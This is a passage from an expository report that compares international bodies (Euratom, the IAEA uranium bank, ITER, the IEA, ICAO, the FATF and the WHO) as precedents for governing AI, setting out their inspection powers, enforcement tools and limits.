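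Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died that autumn, his successors might have been more accommodating. They would still have faced what Zaidi and Dafoe call a trade-off between transparency and security, because monitoring strict enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack while it had no bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe rely mostly on American sources, because historians have written much less about Soviet policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most researchers who study AI governance treat the plan's failure as a warning, though a few have revived the idea of a single controlling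 authority.

### Euratom owns the fuel on paper

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom in 1957, and every EU member now belongs to it. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), Euratom owns special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. The holder also takes the gain or loss if its price changes.

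This kind of ownership transfers very little. When Britain left Euratom in 2020, ownership of the material on its territory passed to the companies that already had the right to use it, and the fuel stayed where it was. Euratom's supply agency also has the formal right to make contracts for nuclear fuel, but power companies usually negotiate the terms and send the agency the contracts to sign.

Euratom's inspectors have much stronger rights than the IAEA's. Under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to consult a government only before an inspector's first visit. Inspectors may enter at any time wherever their work on nuclear material requires it, and may question anyone who handles the material. State officials may go with them but may not delay them. If someone obstructs an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an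 order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

The Commission can also punish companies directly by warning them, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting them under outside administrators for up to four months, or taking away their nuclear material. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a manufacturer at Lingen in Germany, under outside administrators for sending uranium abroad without declaring it. The company challenged the decision at the Court of Justice and lost. If a government breaks the rules, the Commission or another member state can take it to the same court. The IAEA, by contrast, deals with governments and cannot penalise companies.

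The founding countries accepted all this for several reasons:

- **Energy.** They expected to run short of coal and oil, and the Suez crisis of 1956 had just interrupted oil deliveries. Nuclear power looked like the replacement, and none of the smaller countries could afford a full industry alone.
- **Germany.** France wanted a check on West German nuclear work. West Germany, which had already promised not to make atomic weapons, preferred rules that applied to its neighbours too.
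- **American fuel.** The United States was the main source of enriched uranium, and it was willing to supply the Community and let it carry out its own inspections.
- **Experience.** The six had already placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, with a court to settle disputes.

Member governments also kept what mattered most to them. Safeguards do not cover material being processed for defence or held in military establishments under an operational plan, so France could go on to build a bomb. West German ministers and companies disliked public ownership of fuel, but the unlimited right to use it removed most of their objection. The uranium shortage that had made central supply attractive never arrived, and governments went on running their own reactor programmes. Euratom's inspectorate is therefore the part that works best, because it is useful whether or not fuel is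 scarce.

### A fuel store and a shared reactor

The IAEA set up its Low Enriched Uranium Bank to give countries that cannot rely on foreign suppliers less reason to enrich their own uranium. The agency owns the bank's 90 tonnes of uranium, which is in a form suitable for making fuel, and stores it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, that is enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times.

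Power Technology puts the bank's cost at $150 million, all from donors including the United States, the EU and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Kazakhstan has given $400,000, and its national guard protects the site. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in 2010, but the stock was not complete until December 2019.

A member can buy from the IAEA's uranium bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot find fuel anywhere else. It must also have a full safeguards agreement in force, and the Board must not be considering any issue about how that agreement works in practice. Iran, whose enrichment worries other governments most, therefore could not use the bank. Nobody has used it. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that the plant storing the uranium said it had received no requests since December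 2019.

The bank can be useful even if no country draws on it, but its 90 tonnes of uranium would not protect a country with several reactors for long. The IAEA also designed it not to disturb the commercial market, and Russia and the United States have reserves of their own. Members gave up almost nothing to create the bank, which the IAEA stresses does not affect their right to produce nuclear fuel. Few governments, if any, seem to have abandoned enrichment because of the bank.

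ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, designed to release energy by fusion, which joins light atoms rather than splitting heavy ones. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States founded the organisation that owns it under a treaty signed in 2006. The EU pays a little under half the construction cost, and each of the others pays about an eleventh. Members contribute mostly by making components at home, so each member's companies learn to build part of the machine, and all the members share the resulting knowledge.

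ITER has survived bad relations among its members, and Russia has kept delivering parts since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But the project has fallen behind schedule. Its 2024 plan put full fusion operation in 2039, more than two decades after its founders had originally hoped to switch the machine on.

ITER has little authority over its members. In 2008 the US Congress approved about $11 million of the $160 million that the administration had requested for the American share, and the other members could do little about it. Members other than the EU, which hosts the project, may leave once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but they still owe their share of the construction cost. ITER must obey French nuclear safety law, which gives a national regulator power over an international body. In 2022 that regulator held up the assembly of the reactor. ITER will not supply any electricity,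 so its members have shared research rather than energy.

### Oil stocks and the rules for sharing them

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both countries supported Israel. Importing countries competed for the remaining oil, and the price roughly quadrupled. Sixteen of them signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in November 1974, which committed them to hold oil stocks and share supplies in an emergency. The International Energy Agency runs this programme and now has 32 members.

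Members of the International Energy Agency must hold emergency oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, up from 60 days originally. Governments may own the oil or make companies hold it. Net exporters such as Canada and Norway are exempt. The agency reviews members' stocks but cannot fine a country that falls short. Australia was below 90 days for more than a decade from 2012 and kept its membership.

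The sharing scheme would take more authority from governments. If the group loses 7% of its normal supply, every member has to cut consumption by 7%, and members with more than their calculated share of the remaining oil have to pass some on. A 12% loss raises the required cut to 10%. The agency's secretariat decides whether the shortage has reached the threshold, and the measures then take effect unless a special majority of the governing board stops them, so no single government can block the scheme.

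Each member has three votes on the board, and another 100 are divided among members according to their oil consumption. Most binding decisions need 60% of all votes and half of the votes given equally to each member. The United States started with roughly half of the 100 oil votes, so it had great influence but could not pass or block a decision alone.

The agency has never activated this scheme. Sweden asked for it in 1979, when the Iranian revolution had disrupted supplies, and the board did not agree. In 1984 members adopted a more flexible procedure in which they agree on a joint release of stocks and each decides how to contribute. They have used this kind of release six times:

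| Release | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | Up to 2.5 million barrels a day |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | War in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | War in Iran | More than 400 million barrels |

The 2026 release followed the near closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 million barrels a day had passed in 2025, according to The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis*. The 400 million barrels equalled about 20 days of that traffic. All 32 IEA members agreed to the release on 11 March, as Business Standard reported in *IEA to release record 400 million barrels of oil from stockpiles* (2026).

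Each government then set its own pace and its own mix of public and company oil. Newsmax's *IEA* (2026) lists pledges of 195.8 million barrels from the Americas, 108.6 million from Asia and Oceania, and 107.5 million from Europe. Most of the oil from the Americas came from government stocks. In Europe, governments supplied only 32.7 million barrels, and most of the rest came from stocks that companies must hold by law.

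About 100 million barrels of the March pledge had still not reached the market in early October, when diesel prices were at record highs in many countries. President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other G7 countries released more fuel, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). The G7 leaders agreed on 2 October to release 100 million barrels. Five days later the agency's members supported speeding up the March releases, and JPMorgan analysts concluded that the G7 release was largely the same oil still due from March.

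The G7 leaders also said they intended not to restrict energy exports to one another, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market*. In 2026 the country able to withhold the most oil got its way by threatening to do so. The 1974 treaty was meant to spare importers this kind of bargaining by requiring members with plenty of oil to share it under a formula.

The agency itself has no oil to release. By October the American reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, and the agency cannot order the United States to refill it. A member can also leave on a year's notice. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would leave unless the agency changed, mainly because he considered its forecasts of oil demand too low.

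### New proposals

Governments have made few recent proposals for international bodies that would own or allocate energy, and the best known concerned Iran. In 2025 American negotiators suggested a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for several countries, including Iran, under IAEA monitoring. Iran insisted that enrichment continue on its own soil. The consultants of 1946 had also faced the question of where to put plants, because a host country can seize them. In May 2026 Kazakhstan indicated that it would take Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, Grossi told the Financial Times (Dawn, *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT*, 2026). The transfer would need a host country and an agreement on custody, but no new agency.

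Governments have mostly preferred to cooperate on fusion and small reactors through the IAEA. In 2024 the agency and Italy launched a World Fusion Energy Group to bring together governments, companies and researchers. Since 2022 the IAEA has also run an initiative to help national regulators align their requirements for new reactor designs, so that a manufacturer does not need a different version for each country. Each regulator still decides whether a reactor may operate in its country.

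## How do aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies get rules obeyed without inspecting companies?

Aviation regulators, unlike nuclear ones, mostly accept one another's work, so an airliner that one government has certified can land almost anywhere. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, writes the common rules that make this possible and checks how well each government supervises its own airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but other governments can close their airports to airlines from a country that does badly.

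The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, works similarly, except that banks do most of the refusing. Robert Trager (2026), an Oxford researcher who would like an AI body modelled on the two organisations, notes that neither the FATF nor the aviation body inspects companies.

### The quarrel in Chicago

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to agree on rules for peacetime flying. The United States had built most of the world's long-range transport aircraft during the war, and it wanted airlines to be free to choose their routes and fares. Britain feared that American airlines would dominate and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Australia and New Zealand proposed that a single international body own and operate the airliners on the main world routes. The conference rejected that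 proposal, and all that remains of it in the Chicago Convention is a clause allowing ICAO's Council to study international ownership.

Neither the Americans nor the British got what they wanted. Under the Convention, each state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory, and no scheduled airline may fly in without its permission. Pairs of governments have traded these permissions ever since, starting with an American-British deal in Bermuda in 1946. Governments later used their power to turn foreign airlines away to enforce safety rules.

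Technical questions caused much less trouble, and committees agreed on shared standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences while the quarrel over fares went on. The delegates signed the Convention on 7 December 1944, and ICAO began work in 1947.

### How a standard becomes a rule

ICAO's 19 technical annexes to the Convention contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices on matters from runway lights to accident investigation. A panel of specialists drafts a new standard, and the Air Navigation Commission, a group of experts whom governments nominate, sends it to all members for comment. The Council, which the Assembly elects, then adopts it by a two-thirds vote. Members have up to three months to object, and the standard fails only if a majority, currently 97 governments, do so. The process usually takes about two years.

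A standard binds even governments that voted against it or had no seat on the Council, unless they use the opt-out in Article 38 of the Convention. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference. If the standard is an amendment to an existing one, the state has 60 days from adoption to do so. It does not need ICAO's permission, and ICAO passes the notice to every other member. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains that states must give notice of differences from standards but not from recommended practices.

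A state can opt out of ICAO's standards, but other states may then refuse entry to aircraft and pilots that fall short of them. Members have to recognise one another's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. The certificate or licence must also show any standard that the aircraft or pilot does not meet.

The language standard shows how this works. After several accidents in which pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other, ICAO's Council decided in 2003 that those working on international routes must prove they could communicate in English or in the language of the local controllers. Many countries were not going to meet the March 2008 deadline, so ICAO's Assembly asked them to declare how they fell short of the standard and publish a plan for catching up. It also asked other governments not to turn those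 countries' pilots away before March 2011.

Governments have often been careless about declaring where their national rules differ from ICAO's. A pilot who is unaware of an undeclared difference could follow the wrong procedure, and ICAO makes airlines responsible for knowing about these differences.

### Grading the regulator

Since 1999 ICAO has audited every member's aviation regulator, so it no longer depends only on what governments declare. The auditors, some of them on loan from other countries, work through several hundred questions. They ask whether the law gives the regulator enough power, whether it employs enough qualified inspectors and whether it makes airlines correct the faults that those inspectors find. Auditors may visit an airline, but only to see how the regulator has supervised it. The result is a percentage:

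effective implementation = (satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply) × 100

A country with 480 satisfactory answers to 800 questions scores 60%, and the world average is around 70%. ICAO kept the findings confidential at first. In 2006 governments agreed to make them public, and ICAO's website now gives each country's score by subject, such as licensing or accident investigation. A score measures the regulator's paperwork, staffing and procedures, so it does not directly show how likely a country's planes are to crash.

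If auditors find a serious danger that the state does not fix quickly, ICAO marks the country with a "significant safety concern". It did this to Thailand in June 2015, after finding that the regulator had issued airline certificates without proper checks. Japan and South Korea had learned of the problem earlier and had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO supplied the information, but those governments imposed the restrictions. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the mark in October 2017.

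The United States runs its own assessments against ICAO's standards. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has put countries whose airlines serve the United States into two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights but cannot add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

On 25 May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 because the country's aviation regulator did not meet ICAO's minimum standards in several areas. As travel recovered from the pandemic, Mexico's main airlines (Aeroméxico, Volaris and Viva Aerobus) could not open new routes to the United States, their largest foreign market. Delta had to stop selling seats on Aeroméxico's flights as its own. US airlines could still add flights to Mexico, and President Andrés Manuel López Obrador complained that the downgrade benefited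 them.

Mexico's government accepted technical help from the FAA and changed its aviation law in the spring of 2023. The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. The complaint about American airlines was right about the downgrade's effect but not about the reason for it. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010 and restored its rating within about four months, so the problems were not new. But the case shows that when officials judge another country's regulator, airlines in their own country may profit from a bad rating.

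The European Union keeps a public list of airlines that may not fly to its airports. It drew up the first list in March 2006, after a run of fatal crashes, and the European Commission updates it about twice a year on the advice of national experts. An airline can argue its case before the Commission decides and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Ticket sellers must tell customers which airline will carry them and offer a refund if that airline is added to the list.

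The EU's air safety list includes well over a hundred airlines, most of them because the Commission does not trust their national regulator. In July 2007 the Commission banned every Indonesian airline, though few or none were flying to Europe at the time. The Indonesian government still took the ban seriously because it put off tourists and foreign companies. The Commission lifted the ban on the first few airlines in 2009 and on the last in 2018. It added 21 Russian airlines to the list in April 2022, after Russia let them fly foreign-owned planes without valid certificates. EU sanctions had already closed the airspace to them, so the listing changed very little.

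Governments can also reject a large regulator's judgment. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, at first let it keep flying. China grounded it within a day, and the EU and many others followed before the FAA did so on 13 March. ICAO had no part in these decisions. Other countries had relied on the FAA's mistaken certification under mutual recognition, but each could still limit the harm by closing its own airspace to the aircraft.

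### When a state is the offender

ICAO has had much less success when a state itself breaks the Convention. Under Article 84, any member can bring a dispute to the Council, where the parties to the dispute cannot vote. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice. If an airline defies a final decision, every member must close its airspace to that airline, and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default. These formal penalties go further than anything the IAEA's Board can order, but the Council encouraged the parties to settle and for seven decades never ruled on who was right.

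It first did so over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Netherlands and Australia brought a case against Russia in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Convention, which forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Members added the article after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

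In March 2023 the ICAO Council decided it could hear the MH17 case, as Wong and Dreyfus announced for the Australian government in *ICAO Council decision on jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* (2023). Russia walked out of the proceedings in 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council ruled against Russia, by a large majority according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). ICAO described this as its first decision on the merits of a dispute between members.

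The written decision of 30 June 2025 ordered Russia to start talks at once on full reparation, as the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the OSCE's *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2025) reports. Russia appealed on 18 September. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a decision about a state's conduct until the court has ruled, so the order to negotiate has had no legal effect since then. A decision about an airline normally stays in force during an appeal. Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026, and in November it still said it intended to expose bias among the investigators, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

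Russia's main argument, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), rests on Article 89, under which the Convention does not affect a state's "freedom of action" in war. Russia says the missile struck during an armed conflict, so the Council had no authority to judge the case. In case the court rejects this argument, Russia also disputes the Council's standard of proof, its handling of evidence and its finding that Russia was responsible for the missile.

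The Council answered that Article 3 bis leaves room for lawful self-defence and for military operations that comply with the laws of war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, adds that a state that starts a war by aggression cannot use that war to escape its treaty duties. He takes this rule from the articles on treaties in wartime by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law. He concedes that the argument would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative ruling has classed the 2014 fighting in eastern Ukraine as Russian aggression.

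Russia's foreign ministry also complains that Council members are "merely representatives of ICAO member states" and not independent judges, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation — Russian diplomat*. That is true, and a government is unlikely to set aside its alliances when it votes on such a case. But the Soviet Union accepted this arrangement when it joined ICAO in 1970, and the appeal gives Russia the independent judges it says it wants.

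Even a final ruling against Russia might have little effect. The Assembly could suspend Russia's vote, but Russia already lost its Council seat in the 2022 election. Most Western countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines that year because of the invasion of Ukraine, so governments have already used the penalty that normally enforces ICAO's rules. Iran is also resisting the procedure. The International Court of Justice's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025) announced Iran's appeal against another Council decision, in the dispute over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in January 2020.

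North Korea is a clearer example of this limit because it has very few international flights that others could cancel. ICAO's Council objected in 2012, 2016, 2024 and March 2025 to North Korean radio interference with satellite navigation, which planes approaching Seoul depend on. In May 2025 it wrote to the government and asked for a reply within 30 days. When the Council next took up the matter, ICAO recorded that the interference had gone on since October 2024.

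### A task force without a treaty

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that the criminal can spend them. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. Trager describes the founding text as a short paragraph of the summit's final declaration, and no parliament had to ratify it. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

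Those standards are 40 recommendations, including that banks should know who their customers are and report suspicious payments. They are not legally binding. The FATF can change them quickly because it does not need to amend a treaty. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

FATF members review one another. A team from other countries' finance ministries, regulators and police studies a country's laws, then spends two or three weeks there interviewing officials and bankers. It grades separately whether the laws match each of the 40 recommendations and whether the system achieves 11 results, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money. All members discuss the report, and the FATF publishes it. Like ICAO's auditors, the reviewers judge the state's supervision and do not investigate individual banks.

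A country with poor enough grades usually gets a year or more to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on one of two lists, which it updates three times a year:

| List | What the FATF asks of others | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Take the country's weaknesses into account when judging risk | Pakistan, 2018–2022; South Africa, 2023–2025 |
| Black list | Check all dealings with the country more strictly, and in the worst cases apply countermeasures | North Korea, Iran; Myanmar from 2022 |

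A government on the grey list agrees a public plan with the FATF, and reviewers visit again before the country comes off the list. South Africa, for example, rushed two laws through parliament in late 2022 to avoid being listed, but it went on the grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete. It came off in October 2025.

The listing hurts a country because banks may stop doing business there. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to handle payments in dollars. TD Bank, a Canadian lender, agreed in 2024 to pay American authorities about $3 billion for weak controls. A bank that earns a few million a year from a small listed country may decide the business is not worth the risk. The FATF does not ask banks to leave grey-listed countries, but it cannot stop them from leaving.

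### What a listing costs

In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. That is a very heavy penalty for a step that officially calls for little more than caution from banks.

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages, and found that a grey-listed country received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number it sent did not change. A 2017 study by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no clear effect of listing on capital flows.

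The true cost is hard to estimate because countries are listed for having weak institutions, which put investors off anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct for this by comparing countries with similar economic and political conditions, but no correction can be complete. Countries that trade heavily through foreign banks also have more to lose. The evidence supports a real cost for many countries, but 7.6% of GDP is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

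Governments act as though being listed does real harm. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), found in earlier research that countries listed by the FATF brought their terrorist-financing laws into line with its standards sooner than comparable unlisted ones. Trager calls the FATF particularly effective at changing how states behave, which is fair as far as legislation goes. The effect on crime is much less certain. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

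### Who wrote the rules

The FATF published its first blacklist in June 2000. All 15 places on it, including the Bahamas, Nauru, Israel and Russia, were non-members with no vote on the standards or the listing. Small financial centres objected that rich countries were imposing rules by threat. The IMF and the World Bank shared some of this unease, and agreed to use the FATF's standards in their own reviews only if the FATF stopped adding countries to the list. The FATF had removed the last country from it by 2006.

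The present lists, which began a few years later, are somewhat fairer. They also apply to FATF members, including Turkey and South Africa. Countries outside the FATF belong to nine regional bodies that conduct peer reviews using the same method. In 2024 the FATF decided to concentrate on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest more time. But its 40 members still write the recommendations and decide who goes on the lists, and most of the 200 jurisdictions affected are not members.

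The FATF also decides by consensus among governments, so politics affects its decisions. Early in 2018 Pakistan had enough support to stay off the grey list, until China and Saudi Arabia reportedly withdrew theirs. Ukraine has asked several times for Russia to be put on the black list. Members suspended Russia in February 2023 but have not agreed to list it.

The United States is the clearest example of this inequality. In 2016 reviewers gave it the lowest grade for identifying the real owners of American companies, a basic part of the standards, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the list. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American-founded companies from it, and no one expects banks to stop dealing in dollars as a result.

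### Why a closed market works as a penalty

Both bodies depend on others being willing to refuse business with the country at fault, and on that refusal hurting the country much more than it hurts them. The United States could do without extra Mexican flights for 28 months, while Mexico's airlines could not easily replace their largest foreign market. A large bank loses little by closing its accounts in a small country. The threat is weaker if the offender has little foreign business to lose, as with North Korea, or if it controls a market that everyone else needs.

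The other condition is that most governments want a common rule, whatever its exact content. Airlines gain when runway lights and radio phrases are the same everywhere, and every government loses from a crash. That explains why so few states use Article 38 to depart from the common rules on matters that affect foreign pilots. Governments did not share an interest in fares and routes in 1944, so they left these out of the common rules.

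Money laundering lies somewhere between the two. Banks like uniform requirements, but some small states made money from secrecy and did not want to give it up. The FATF therefore has to rely more on the threat of exclusion than ICAO does, and it faces more complaints about fairness.

A state regains little freedom by leaving either body. It can quit ICAO on a year's notice, but its airlines would still need permission to land abroad, and foreign regulators would still ask whether they met ICAO's standards. Leaving the FATF would not keep a state off its lists, because the FATF can list countries that never joined.

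## How much authority does the WHO have in a health emergency?

The WHO's main legal tool is the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. Under the Regulations, its Director-General can declare an emergency against the wishes of the country concerned but cannot make any government act on it. A country that reports a dangerous outbreak can lose foreign air routes, tourists and export orders even though it has done what the rules require, whereas in aviation a country risks losing routes for having a weak regulator. The WHO therefore has to persuade governments to report disease early, and persuade other governments not to punish them for it.

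### What a government has to report

The World Health Assembly, where each WHO member has one vote, adopted the International Health Regulations in 1969 to stop the spread of six diseases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. The Regulations did not cover SARS, a new respiratory disease that appeared in southern China in late 2002 and that Chinese officials played down for months. In 2005 the Assembly rewrote the Regulations to cover any event that might spread disease across borders.

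A government must now ask whether an unusual event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza, regardless of the answers. The 24 hours start with the government's own assessment, not the first patient, so a reluctant health ministry can delay for weeks without missing the deadline.

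The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It must first ask the country concerned to verify the report, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. The WHO may then offer to help assess the outbreak on site. If the government refuses, the WHO cannot send staff in and can only share what it knows with other countries. The Regulations have no equivalent of the IAEA's routine inspections.

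### Who declares an emergency

A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the government of the affected country. If they have not agreed within 48 hours on whether the event qualifies, the Director-General chooses an Emergency Committee of experts from a standing roster, hears its opinion and then makes the decision.

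In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's emergency committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. Governments have given the Director-General a good deal of authority over this decision, since neither the affected country nor a majority of other countries can stop the declaration.

States have given the WHO far less authority over the response to an emergency than over declaring one. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. The amended Regulations, circulated with the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), define these recommendations as "non-binding advice".

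A government may go further than the WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would protect its people equally well. If it holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, it must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider. Another country harmed by the measure can ask for talks, but it can take the dispute to arbitration only if both countries have accepted arbitration.

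### What happened in 2020

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China picked up a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The next day the WHO asked the Chinese government to verify it, and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for a reply. China confirmed on 20 January that the new coronavirus was passing between people.

The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly, so Tedros waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, when China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and the rest of the world had fewer than 100. On the committee's advice, he recommended no restrictions on travel or trade.

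Many governments ignored this. The United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 7 February the WHO had counted 72 countries with travel restrictions, only 23 of which had reported them. By late April the UN's tourism agency found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked.

Rejecting the advice did not in itself breach the Regulations, which allow stricter measures. Failing to report those measures usually was a breach, but the 49 governments that did not report theirs faced no consequences. Governments also had reason to doubt the advice. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders in March 2020 and kept deaths very low until most people had vaccines. Modelling by Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues in 2020 gave the WHO some support, finding that even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would do little to slow the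 epidemic unless countries also reduced transmission at home.

Two reviews came out in May 2021. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It criticised governments most harshly, because most of them waited to see what would happen and wasted February. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The other review, by an expert committee convened under the Regulations, found that the rules were mostly sound and that governments had failed to follow them.

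The panel's proposal to give the WHO a right of access would have made more difference than an earlier declaration. Eight extra days of warning would have helped little if governments were going to waste the following month. Without a right of access, the WHO could investigate the origin of the virus only as far as China allowed. A WHO-led team reached Wuhan in January 2021, but Chinese officials did not give it the raw data on the earliest patients. In July China rejected a second study that would have included audits of laboratories. The IAEA's Board can find a state in breach for obstructing inspectors, but the Regulations provide no board that could have done the same with China.

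### Binding a country by its silence

Unlike most treaties, the Health Regulations bind every member that does not object in time. The WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt such rules by a simple majority. Governments then have 10 months to reject an amendment, which takes effect after 12 months for those that do not.

Countries used to have 18 months to object to amendments. The Assembly shortened this period in 2022, but Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the change. Those four therefore had until March 2026 to object to the next set of amendments, eight months longer than other countries.

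That set, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024, made several changes:

- **A higher level of alarm.** The Director-General can now also declare a "pandemic emergency" when a disease is spreading widely, or probably will, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.
- **Vaccines and medicines.** The WHO must work to remove barriers to poorer countries' access to them. Governments promise to help, "subject to applicable law and available resources".
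- **Money.** A new mechanism helps countries to find funds for detecting and controlling disease.
- **Oversight.** A committee of all the parties follows how countries apply the rules, in a "non-punitive" manner.

The amendments gave the WHO no right to enter a country and no power to enforce its advice. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, criticized the amendments for putting few concrete duties on rich countries to share medicines, money or technology.

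The State Department said in June 2024 that the amendments fully respected national sovereignty. A new American administration rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, claiming that they would let the WHO order lockdowns. Israel and Italy rejected them too. Italy did so even though the Council of the European Union (2025) had invited member states to accept the amendments without reservations.

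### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19 exposed how unevenly countries had shared vaccines, the WHO's members spent more than three years negotiating a separate treaty. The Assembly adopted this Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025. A committee had voted 124 to 0 for it the day before, with 11 abstentions and 59 countries absent, including the United States, according to *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025), an article on the socialist news site WSWS.

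The agreement works more like an ordinary treaty than the Regulations do:

| | Health Regulations | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| If a government does nothing | The rules bind it | It stays outside |
| Later amendments | Bind every party that does not object within ten months | Bind only parties that accept them, but technical annexes may bind any party that does not object within six months |
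| Disputes between countries | Arbitration if both accept it | Arbitration if both accept it |
| Leaving | No procedure | One year's notice, after two years as a party |

Under Article 22 of the WHO pandemic agreement (WHO, 2025), the secretariat and the Director-General have no authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require a government to ban travellers, "impose vaccination mandates" or "implement lockdowns". Many of the agreement's duties include qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "subject to available resources". The body that reviews how countries carry out these duties can make only non-binding recommendations.

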